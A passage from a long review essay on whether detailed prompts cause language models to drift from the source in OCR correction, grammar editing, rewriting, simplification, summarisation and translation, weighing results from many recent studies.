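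Still, the result shows that longer input does not by itself cause over-editing. The expert comments in the essay experiments tripled the shift in grammar edits, but those comments suggested changes, whereas the unrelated sentences in a batch contain no suggestions for changing one another. However, a fair test of length would add neutral text, and batching doesn't quite do that because each added sentence also has to be corrected.

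### Why nearly clean scans suffer most

Libraries have turned millions of old newspapers and books into searchable text with optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads letters from page images. OCR makes mistakes, and a language model can repair many of them from the text alone. But the model can also replace an old word on the page with a modern one.

*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compared systems from four teams on English, French and German texts from the 17th to the 20th century. One part of the test used pages from old German books at three levels of noise. On the cleanest pages, the best system reduced the share of wrong characters from 0.40% to 0.29%, removing about 28% of the errors. On the noisiest pages, the best system reduced it from 5.46% to 0.82%, removing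 about 85% of the errors.

Much of the gap arises because clean text has fewer errors to fix but about as many correct characters to spoil. A model that fixes 80% of wrong characters and spoils 0.4% of correct ones would reduce the errors in a noisy text of 10,000 characters from 546 to about 147. In a clean text of the same length with 40 errors, it would fix 32 but introduce about 40, leaving about 48. Ehrmann and colleagues therefore included a baseline that returns the text unchanged, which is hard to beat on clean text.

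An average error rate can also hide how unevenly a system damages the text. On the French texts, a system from the Moroccan school ENSIAS improved far more passages than it worsened, but its overall error rate was slightly higher than that of the uncorrected text (1.85% against 1.76%), so the damage must have been concentrated in a minority of passages. The competition's scoring also ignored capital letters and punctuation, which suits search engines but means that needless changes to either weren't counted.

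Spelling raises the same problem of deciding what counts as drift. Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, found that GPT-4o removed 58.1% of character errors from 18th-century English texts when the scoring treated the old long s and the modern s as the same letter, and 34.9% when it didn't. For Finnish, where older texts often use w for v, the stricter scoring turned an 11.9% improvement into a 10.1% deterioration. A historian of printing and a reader searching for a name could reasonably score the same output differently.

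Few studies show how the detail of the prompt affects this task. Bourne (2024) set out to measure, among other things, the value of describing a text's social and cultural background in the prompt. According to Kanerva and colleagues, the models in that study removed, at best, more than 60% of character errors. Boros, Ehrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Correction of Historical Text Transcripts with Large Language Models*, compared prompts of increasing complexity and concluded that models were poor at the task. The two studies used different texts, so we can learn little about prompts from their opposite conclusions.

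The competition doesn't show whether detailed prompts make models overcorrect either. All four teams told their models to correct faithfully, and the teams that gave more guidance also used different models. There seems to be no test that adds detail to the prompt while keeping the model and pages the same, and separately counts the damage to correct passages.

### When the prompt points to possible errors

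One team in the competition, from the University of La Rochelle, trained a model to correct OCR text, then made a second version whose prompt listed words that another program had flagged as possible errors. The second version did worse. The team blamed a shortage of training data for the more complicated system. That may be right, but a similar result appears in grammar correction.

In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) first made GPT-3.5 over-edit on purpose. They replaced an instruction to keep the sentence structure "unchanged as much as possible" with "find as many errors as you can". On BEA-2019, precision fell from 52.8 to 48.2 and recall rose from 51.7 to 54.8, which lowered F0.5 from 52.6 to 49.4. The two prompts were about equally long, so the difference came from the content of the instructions.

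Park and colleagues then used a far more detailed prompt to ask other models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-Turbo, to repair the over-edited sentences. The prompt supplied the original sentence, the over-edited version and a cautious version from a smaller model, with tags marking every word that either version had replaced, added or removed. It also explained overcorrection and undercorrection and asked the model to avoid both. Recall rose, but precision fell and the overall score dropped, by more for GPT-4-Turbo than for GPT-4o-mini.

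This prompt differed in several ways from the ones that worked for Karpo and Chernodub. Their sample corrections came from human experts, and two of the eight showed a sentence that needed no change. The tagged hints in this prompt came from other systems, and only about half of the edits in the over-edited version matched the expert's. The tags showed where those systems had made a change but didn't indicate whether it was right. The prompt also asked for "proper grammar and clarity", and clarity can justify rewording a sentence that has no errors.

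The models were also older, and Park and colleagues did not remove the tags, drafts and definitions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them did the harm. The over-edited drafts contained useful information. A small model that Park and colleagues trained to repair them reached a precision of 78.0 on the BEA-2019 test set, up from 51.9 for the drafts. The prompted models did not use the drafts as well, even with a warning against overcorrection.

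Whether added detail helps or harms therefore depends on whether it rules edits out or suggests them. For the clinic's paragraph, "change a word only if it breaks a rule of grammar" rules edits out. "Check carefully for anything wrong, unclear or awkward" is about as long, but it gives the model reasons to change sentences that were fine. A list of error types can do either, depending on how tightly it defines them. Limits can also make models miss errors. In grammar correction, the bare instruction to make minimal edits had this effect, although the revised prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised both precision and recall. A writer who wants a tool to catch every error may prefer the looser instruction and check the extra changes by hand.

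## What happens to content when a rewrite must meet several requirements?

A user who asks for a simpler, shorter or more formal text expects much of the wording to change, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of drift. Researchers who separate the requested changes from the rest find that models often alter properties the user never mentioned, and often state the source's claims with more certainty than the source does. It is harder to tell whether additional requirements make these problems worse, because some requirements increased drift, others reduced it, and several of the scores used in this research barely measure faithfulness.

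### Measuring side effects as distance

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) used fixed formulas to measure four properties of a text. Reading difficulty is a US school grade calculated from sentence and word length. Nouns, adjectives, articles and prepositions raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. Lexical diversity reflects how long a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, and length is the number of words.

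They rescaled each property so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of values in about 8,300 news articles, Reddit posts, book extracts and television recaps. For reading difficulty, 0 is roughly third grade and 1 roughly the end of high school. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request to rewrite it specifies a move to another point.

Call the source s, the target t and the model's output o. Double bars stand for the length of a move, and u is a step of length 1 in the requested direction, from s toward t. The three measures are:

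steering error = ‖t − o‖

miscalibration = |(t − o) · u| ÷ ‖t − s‖

orthogonality = ‖(t − o) − ((t − o) · u)u‖ ÷ ‖o − s‖

Steering error is how far the output ends up from the target. Miscalibration is the part of that error along the requested direction, where the model went too far or not far enough. Orthogonality measures side effects, and is the part of the error at right angles to the requested direction divided by the distance the output moved.

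Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read and says nothing about formality. If we write each text's scores as (difficulty, formality), the source is at (0.3, 0.4), the target is at (0.6, 0.4), and the output is at (0.5, 0.6). In school grades, the source is at about grade 6, the user wants grade 9, and the model produces a grade 8 text that is more formal than the source.

- The requested move is (0.3, 0), and the remaining error is (0.1, −0.2), so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22.
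- The error along the requested direction is 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 0.33. The model stopped a third of the way short.
- The error at right angles is 0.2, and the model's own move, (0.2, 0.2), has a length of 0.28. Orthogonality is 0.2 ÷ 0.28 = 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested move and the actual move. Here, that angle is 45 degrees. A model that returns the source unchanged has a miscalibration of 1 but no side effects.

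When a request covers several properties, orthogonality also rises if the model changes them in the wrong proportions. If a user asks to raise difficulty and formality by 0.3 each, and the model raises them by 0.3 and 0.1, orthogonality is 0.45 even though nothing else changed. The four formulas also don't measure meaning, so reversing a claim would hardly affect their results. Chang and colleagues screened out rewrites unrelated to the source but did not check individual claims.

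### Side effects across 2,048 requests

The main test combined 64 source texts with 32 goals each, for 2,048 requests. Each request named three of the four properties, as in "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", and used "slightly" or "much" to indicate small or large changes. The models were current in 2024 and early 2025, and the most recent included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3.

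Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects decreased much less. Llama 3.3 had the best median orthogonality, 0.718, which corresponds to a move about 46 degrees off the requested direction. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for outputs placed at random.

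A rewrite can drift from its source partly because models treat some properties as linked. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal as well. Its steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test showed the same pattern. Making a legal notice easier to read but just as formal is therefore difficult for models. A test that only counted followed instructions could miss an unwanted change in formality, because the user may never have mentioned formality.

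Chang and colleagues also compared prompts using the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Their default prompt included a preservation instruction that applied even if the result sounded awkward. They then replaced that instruction with suggestions for making the requested changes, such as combining short sentences and using fewer contractions. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe.

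Adding the preservation instruction to the plain request somewhat reduced side effects. The instruction therefore seems to have made the model more cautious in general, including about the change the user wanted. Similarly, in grammar correction, the bare instruction to make minimal edits led models to miss more errors. However, the drop to 0.444 reflects two simultaneous changes to the prompt and comes from a single small model.

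When Chang and colleagues sampled four rewrites from the small model for each request and kept the one closest to the target, its median steering error fell to 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Doubling the number of samples after that brought only small gains.

### Closer to the goal, further from the source

Chang and colleagues then trained the small Llama with reinforcement learning on requests that each named either reading difficulty or formality. For each reward, the table gives averages on 1,024 requests about texts that were not in the training data.

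| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Reward for reaching the target | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Reward for the requested property only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for avoiding side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training for the full target cut steering error by more than half but did not reduce side effects. When the reward covered only the requested property, side effects more than doubled, because a reward for difficulty alone did not discourage changes in formality.

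BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences the rewrite shares with the source, also fell from 0.864 to 0.529 after training. The earlier score was high partly because the untrained model often changed very little. Its miscalibration was close to 1, the score for an unchanged text, and it returned the source word for word in 13.2% of cases. Training eliminated this copying because a copy never reaches a new target.

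Much of the lost overlap comes from changes the prompt requested, but the reward measured only the distance to the target, not whether the rewrite kept the facts. In one informal rewrite, "thrust into the limelight" became "totally getting roasted", and an accusation became "all like super angry at this guy". Filler words also lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. When rewriting formally, the trained model sometimes raised the score by adding details. A model can therefore meet style targets more accurately while becoming less faithful to the source.

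### Simplification with more rules

Text simplification has two requirements, to make a text easier to read and to preserve its meaning. The standard score, SARI, compares the words a system added, kept and deleted with those in simplifications written by people. Scores range from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

In *THM@SimpleText 2025*, Hofmann, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2025) simplified 9,160 short scientific texts for a competition. They used a program to mark technical terms with square brackets and instructed the model to replace or explain those terms. In the longer of two prompts, they also described the model as a simplification system without specialist knowledge, told it to leave sentence structure alone, and gave more instructions about the output format. The longer prompt scored lower than the concise one with both GPT-4.1-nano (38.2 against 39.6) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (25.9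 against 29.3).

Hofmann and colleagues assume that the extra instructions diluted the model's attention to the task, but they did not test this, and another of their results counts against it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a third prompt, which cast the model as an expert speaking at a conference, scored 32.3, higher than the concise prompt, even though it too was longer and told the model not to simplify the structure.

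The scores are also doubtful. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 28.9 when prompted to make the texts *more* complex, higher than its score for simplifying them with the longer prompt. SARI is a poor guide to faithfulness too. In simplifying a sentence about telephone programs that help adults with cancer to manage their symptoms, GPT-4.1-nano kept "adults with cancer" with the longer prompt but wrote only "people" with the concise prompt, which scored higher.

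Perstin, Färber and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Guided Prompting for Document-Level Text Simplification*, compared three prompts for rewriting news articles at an elementary level. The plain prompt asked for simpler language and short sentences that kept the original meaning. The step-by-step prompt told the model to identify the main ideas, cut inessential details, replace difficult words, split long sentences and check that all the facts remained. The constraint prompt prohibited changing the facts, required the model to keep every name and number, and asked for common words and sentences of no more than 12 to 15 words.

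The table also includes LENS scores. LENS is a metric trained on human ratings of simplifications, and Perstin and colleagues use it to assess whether simplifications preserve meaning. Higher is better for both scores.

| Model | SARI, plain | SARI, steps | SARI, constraints | LENS, plain | LENS, steps | LENS, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 34.2 | 73.9 | 64.7 | 69.5 |
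| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 67.6 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.7 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 69.1 |
| Sonar | 37.5 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 31.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 39.8 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 53.7 |

The constraint prompt had the best SARI score for every model, but its LENS score was always lower than the plain prompt's. Perstin and colleagues chose it for their later experiments because of its SARI scores. There were no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the constraints made the articles more or less faithful. The prompt also combined instructions to preserve facts with instructions to change the style, which could have had opposite effects.

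The step-by-step prompt lowered LENS for every model and had no consistent effect on SARI. Two of its steps conflict, because a model that removes secondary details can't also preserve all the original facts.

Longer prompts helped more when the added text was examples. Perstin and colleagues added three similar articles, each with its simplification, to the constraint prompt. Both SARI and LENS rose for four of the five models, by 4.1 and 11.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. These four models' rewrites also became slightly harder to read, so the examples probably made the models more conservative. Llama 3.2 could not use the examples, and its LENS score fell by 37 points.

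A model can also score high for preserved meaning by leaving the text as it is. In *Simplify-This*, Cohen, Bul and colleagues (2026) tried ten kinds of prompt on models with fewer than a billion parameters. With the prompts that scored best on LENS, the models often returned more than half of the sentences unchanged. These models are much weaker than current chatbots, but the same scoring problem made the untrained Llama appear to have few side effects.

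### Summaries with a format or a length limit

A summary must omit something, so missing content is not necessarily drift. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) describes a small pilot in which six models summarized eight abstracts about yeast. The simplest prompt was the word "Summarise" followed by the text. The next asked for "a concise abstract", and the most complex also specified five sections, from background to conclusion.

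Asking for a concise abstract significantly lowered the summary's overlap with the source on all three measures of meaning. With the five sections added, the results did not differ significantly from those of the simplest prompt. The average across all six measures of overlap was 0.545 for the simplest prompt, 0.505 for the concise abstract and 0.576 for the version with sections. The most complex prompt scored highest on average, which suggests that complexity did not cause the drop. The word "concise" is a more likely cause, because a shorter summary shares less with its source.

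Jaaouine and King also lengthened the simplest prompt by repeating one or two randomly chosen sentences from the abstract. Average overlap rose to 0.646 with one sentence and 0.680 with two. The extra length did not reduce overlap in this case, though the repetition may have encouraged copying. Nobody checked the summaries for false statements.

A length limit may improve faithfulness. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had models summarize 100 Arabic texts, first freely and then in at most 50 words. Five model judges compared each summary with its source. The share of unfaithful verdicts fell from 7.20% to 5.04% with the limit.

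The individual verdicts make this result much weaker. One of the six models wrote summaries only in the unlimited condition. For the other five, one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated 13.4% of summaries unfaithful without the limit and 2.2% with it. The other four judges averaged 5.75% in both conditions, so the whole improvement comes from one judge. Shorter summaries also contain fewer statements that could be wrong. The experiment shows that a strict limit did not make these summaries less faithful, but it is poor evidence that the limit helped.

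Asking for accuracy has backfired in at least one large study. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries for conclusions broader than those in the source. In the clinic's case, such a summary might change "most of the 40 patients were satisfied" to "patients are satisfied with the pump". Models were about twice as likely to overgeneralize when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. A general request for accuracy doesn't specify which details to keep, such as the number of patients or the past tense.

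### What happens to "may" and "roughly"

Words that express doubt are easy to lose in a rewrite, because the sentence still reads well without them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. Five models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers or rewrote them as if for The New York Times. They also paraphrased sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for a patient. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the source or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did, although the raters often disagreed.

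The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which the level of certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
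| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Asking for a news style increased distortion in all five models, while asking for a version written for patients reduced it in four of them. The choice of style therefore matters more than adding a requirement. Belem and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini adopted the conventions of science journalism, with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the source's "We find", and its distortion rose by only 7 points.

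Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. Repeated paraphrasing can increase the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical texts more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Changes to the prompt reduced distortion but did not eliminate it.

Telling models to preserve the source had a similarly limited effect on longer medical documents. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarize clinical notes for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. With a plain prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked statements into definite ones, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". A longer prompt that told them to use only the source, add no diagnoses and keep hedged statements hedged reduced this distortion but did not fully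 prevent it.

An audit from November 2026 shows how a model can miss such an instruction while following the others. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) had Gemma 4 31B rewrite 80 short passages. The model had to copy one protected sentence exactly and reword all the others, vary the syntax and organization, avoid the original phrasing, and stay within 15% of the original length. It also had to retain all factual claims and qualifications.

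Gemma copied the protected sentence correctly in all 80 passages and missed the length target in 16. A reviewer read 24 of the rewrites and found a further change to the content in 20. One rewrite stated a tentative inference about cosmic structures as fact. Another source said that "much of what we 'know'" rests on other people's knowledge. The rewrite called our expertise "merely a byproduct of the hidden labor of others", which drops "much of" and adds a dismissive tone.

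These counts come from one reviewer and one rewriting model, and Kaliutau did not try a shorter set of requirements for comparison. The most likely cause is the instruction to reword every other sentence. A model that can't reuse the original phrasing has to reword each hedge, and few substitutes have exactly the same strength.

The audit's main experiment tested whether model judges notice such changes. The protected sentence in each passage contained a planted error, such as "always" in place of "often" or "exactly" in place of "roughly". Four judges compared the altered passage with the original, first with only the planted error and then with the surrounding text rewritten too. In a third condition, the judges saw the same rewrites and were also given a checklist for examining qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and causal claims. The table shows how many altered passages each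 judge wrongly approved.

| Judge | Planted change only | Rewritten passage | Rewritten passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

All four judges approved the same error more often once the text around it had changed. Some identified the error and still approved the passage. DeepSeek approved one passage after describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that left the overall meaning intact, but rejected the same passage because of that shift when it used the checklist.

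The checklist made the judge's prompt longer and far more effective, because it named the kinds of change that count. It may also make judges too strict. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the source only by an added heading, compared with 4 of 78 without it. Kaliutau did not test the checklist on faithful full rewrites, so nobody yet knows how many of them judges using it would reject.

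## Do guidelines and briefs make translations less accurate?

A translation brief describes who will read a text, what it is for and what tone suits it. Translation changes nearly every word of the source, so only drift in content matters here. Briefs clearly help larger models find the right tone. It is less certain that they improve accuracy, and a brief can stop a small model from translating at all.

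### Briefs in more than 50 languages

Merx and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the idea that added detail causes drift. They had models translate 504 English sentences into each of five languages, with and without a short brief. For example, the brief for "I am glad that you agree" asked for a casual, sarcastic message between female friends. A model judge scored each translation out of 100 for meaning and for how well it suited the brief (adaptedness). The table shows how the brief changed the average scores.

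| Model | Change in meaning score | Change in adaptedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −4.7 | +1.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.4 | +11.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.0 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +3.6 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +2.4 | +9.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.7 | +10.4 |

On average, the three larger Gemma models gained 10.2 points in adaptedness and 2.6 in meaning. On a second collection of texts, covering more than 50 languages, Gemma 3 27B gained 16.9 points in adaptedness and 5.7 in meaning, and all but one language benefited.

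Briefs helped most with informal writing. In the second collection, the same model's meaning scores for social media posts rose by 10 to 13 points in French, Indonesian and Ukrainian. For news, they fell by 1.5 points in French and 0.2 in Ukrainian, but rose by 0.9 in Indonesian. Merx and colleagues suggest that models write in a fairly formal style by default, which already suits news, so a brief has little to correct.

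The gain in meaning is less certain than the gain in adaptedness, because the judge read the brief before giving both scores. When Merx and colleagues hid the brief from the judge and asked only about meaning, the gains for Gemma 3 27B became losses, going from +2.4 to −2.3 for French and from +1.2 to −3.4 for Khmer. Adaptedness still rose when the judge could see the brief but not the source.

The sarcastic message shows how this can happen. Without the brief, Gemma wrote "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", which is correct but stiff. With the brief, it wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement". The English sentence has no equivalent of "Ah" or "finalement" (roughly "after all"). Both help convey the sarcasm, so a judge given the brief can accept them, but a judge without it may count them as additions.

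Merx and colleagues point out that the judge without the brief had less information, and that they never compared its scores with human ratings. The losses therefore don't prove drift, and the gains need the same caution. For the larger models, briefs seem to have had little effect on meaning in either direction.

### A small model that stopped translating

Gemma 3 4B is the clear exception. Merx and colleagues counted an output as a critical failure if it was in the wrong language or was not a translation. The model's critical failure rate ranged from 2.4% to 7.5% across languages without a brief, and from 4.8% to 45.5% with one. It often wrote Indonesian when the prompt asked for Javanese, and sometimes answered a question in the source text instead of translating it.

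The Javanese translations that didn't fail scored 14.7 points higher than before on how well they suited their briefs. Merx and colleagues conclude that following instructions and writing in a less familiar language compete for a small model's limited capacity. But most of the failures disappeared when they trained a small add-on to the model on about 7,800 English sentences, each with a brief and a translation by the 27B model. Failures fell from 16.5% to zero in Ukrainian and from 45.5% to 4.0% in Javanese. An add-on trained only on Ukrainian reduced the Javanese failures to 7.6%.

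It seems likely that the model could already translate into Javanese but had not learned to treat the brief as guidance for that task. If it had lacked the capacity to do both, training on a different language should not have helped so much. Size alone doesn't explain the problem either, since Qwen3.5 4B had almost no failures in Indonesian with or without a brief.

Merx and colleagues also tested whether other kinds of added text had the same effect as a brief. For Gemma 3 12B, replacing the standard sample translations with five similar to the source sentence raised the meaning score by 0.8 points. Supplying the surrounding paragraph and marking one sentence to translate lowered the score by 2.5 points for Gemma 3 12B and 3.1 points for Gemma 3 27B. However, the 27B model did slightly better than the baseline when it translated the whole paragraph as a numbered list.

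The 27B model's meaning score rose by 0.8 when it first used the paragraph to write its own brief and then translated the sentence with only that brief. The information came from the same paragraph in both cases, so the form of the added text mattered more than whether text was added.

Content from sample translations in a prompt can end up in the output. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), Llama 3.2 11B often inserted information that appeared in several of the prompt's examples but not in the source. The same prompt did not noticeably lower the quality of GPT-4's translations.

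### Twelve rules for translating tweets

A brief leaves the model to work out what a casual tone requires, whereas guidelines specify how to handle each feature of a text. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) tested guidelines on four collections of social media posts. The human translators of each collection had followed different rules for things such as slang, hashtags and swearing. The researchers turned each set of rules into 12 instructions, such as "Copy emojis and emoticons as they are", and gave them to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

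The three models responded very differently:

- Llama 3.1 8B generally did worse with guidelines, losing up to 6 COMET points (out of 100) on tweets about the football World Cup. It also refused to translate more posts. On the collection where it had refused most often, the rate rose from 3% to as much as 8%, probably because every set of guidelines told it to keep profanity.
- Tower 7B, a model trained specifically for translation, mostly ignored the guidelines. Its score never rose by more than 0.6 points, and its wording hardly changed.
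- Gemma 2 9B gained up to about 9 points on a collection of French tweets.

Refusals explain only part of Llama's loss. Llama refused at most 4% of the World Cup tweets, which could lower its average by no more than 4 points even if every refusal scored zero. The guidelines must have made some of the other translations worse, or at least less like the reference translations.

Gemma's gain came mostly from keeping usernames it had been leaving out. The French tweets contained 88 usernames per 100 lines, but Gemma's translations without guidelines contained only 11. All four sets of guidelines told the model to copy usernames, so any of them helped, including those written for other collections. Gemma also tended to soften swearing unless the guidelines prohibited it. Without guidelines, it translated a vulgar French phrase for a bad start to the day as "a rough awakening", and with them as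 "a shitty wake-up". In both respects, the longer prompt made the translation more faithful.

But the guidelines also introduced errors. One rule was to correct spelling and another was to preserve repeated letters, and a word like "niceeee" falls under both. Gemma sometimes dropped the extra letters and sometimes repeated a letter endlessly. The rules on profanity caused it to add swear words that weren't in the source. When preserving an abbreviation for "now", it wrote "my life is sad rn now", which is redundant.

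Nishimwe and colleagues gave all 12 rules at once, so the number of rules may have contributed to these errors. But the rules on spelling and repeated letters conflict with each other, and they would still conflict in a shorter list.

### Several constraints at once

Commercial translation often involves stricter requirements, such as using an approved glossary or keeping a web page's code working. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 4,506 requests with one constraint and 2,838 with two or three, in seven languages. It divided the constraints into two groups.

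- Five are pass-or-fail: using the glossary's terms, keeping a data format such as JSON or HTML intact, preserving separators and placeholders, leaving code untranslated, and keeping the tags around protected passages.
- Two are graded from 0 to 1: matching the requested style, and making sense in light of the background information supplied.

The score for a request multiplies the two groups:

score = (product of the pass-or-fail scores) × (average of the graded scores)

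Suppose a prompt supplies a glossary and background information and asks for a formal style. A translation that uses every glossary term and scores 0.8 for context and 0.6 for style gets 1 × 0.7 = 0.7, where the second factor is the average of the context and style scores. A translation that misses one glossary term gets zero. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because a polished translation is useless to a customer if it breaks the page.

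They measured translation quality separately with a version of COMET. The table gives both scores as percentages for six of the models. The open models ran without thinking, which has its own effects on translation.

| Model | Constraints met, one | Constraints met, several | Quality, one | Quality, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 69.7 |
| Hy-MT2 A3B | 91.9 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 74.8 |
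| Gemma 4 31B | 84.0 | 72.6 | 83.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.5 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 72.6 | 57.2 | 80.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 40.9 | 7.5 | 70.2 | 52.7 |

The table can't show whether the extra constraints caused these models' quality to drop by 11 to 17 points, because the two sets of requests use different texts. Four of the six models lost about 13 or 14 points of quality, although their ability to meet the constraints fell by anywhere from 4 to 15 points. Harder texts in the second set would produce that pattern. Measuring the effect of the constraints would require translating the same texts with and without them.

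The scores for meeting constraints are also hard to compare. A model that satisfies each of two pass-or-fail constraints 90% of the time will satisfy both only 81% of the time if the failures are independent, even if neither constraint makes the other harder. But Sun and colleagues deliberately made the individual constraints in the second set easier so that they could fit together. Combining constraints lowered scores most for data formats, from above 94% to between 55% and 72%.

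Sun and colleagues also subtract each model's constraint score from its quality score on the single-constraint requests and call the result an alignment tax. They interpret a negative figure, such as Gemini's, as a sign that the model sometimes translates less fluently in order to meet the constraint. The difference can't show this, because the two scores measure different things on different scales. The models that met more constraints generally also translated better.

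Other experiments give clearer evidence that added instructions can lower translation quality. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) describes an entry to WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Two small general-purpose models scored slightly lower on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, when they were given a list of required terms.

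A length limit can lower translation quality much more. *Index-Translate* (2026) describes a family of translation models that can be used for dubbing, where a translation has to take about as long to speak as the original. Doubling the training reward for matching the number of syllables raised the share of translations within 10% of the target from 63% to 74%, but lowered translation quality from 0.76 to 0.69. This changed the training rather than the prompt, but the conflict is the same as with the 30-word limit on the clinic's paragraph.

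### Plain prompts and fuller ones

The experiments so far mostly relied on automatic scores, but Lai and Li (2026) used human evaluators in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper El País into Chinese with four prompts. One gave only the task, one added the role of an expert translator, one added where the text was published, and the fullest combined these into a brief. They wrote each prompt in three languages, for 12 translations per prompt, and found that the prompt's language made little difference.

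Two professional translators marked the errors and agreed on a final list. In this version of MQM, each translation starts with 10 points and loses some for every error, so higher scores are better. The last column shows BLEU, which here measures how closely the wording matches a professional's translation.

| Prompt | Human score | Style errors per translation | Major style errors per translation | Mistranslations in all 12 | BLEU |
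|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 7.84 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 48.8 |
| Expert role | 8.35 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 3 | 48.3 |
| Publication | 8.30 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3 | 48.4 |
| Full brief | 8.66 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 46.6 |

The full brief reduced major style errors by three quarters. It helped with awkward sentences but not with phrases that a native writer wouldn't use, which stayed at about 40 per prompt.

The evaluators found no mistranslations with the plain prompt, however, and three with each of the fuller prompts. This is the only sign in the study that added detail made the translations less faithful, and it is a weak one. Three errors per prompt could come from a single passage that went wrong in each of the three prompt languages, and the study covered only four articles and one model. The counts are too small to settle whether detail reduces faithfulness, but they show why an overall quality score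 is a poor test of it. Most of the errors were errors of style, so the fuller prompts scored higher despite having more mistranslations.

One possible safeguard is to tell the model in the brief not to add any information. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) recommends this, along with having a person check the result.

In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) judged shorter prompts "somewhat preferable". They took four prompts from entrants to an earlier WMT competition, added misspellings, clumsy phrases and slang, and tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs. The choice of prompt generally affected translation quality more than realistic mistakes in the prompt did.

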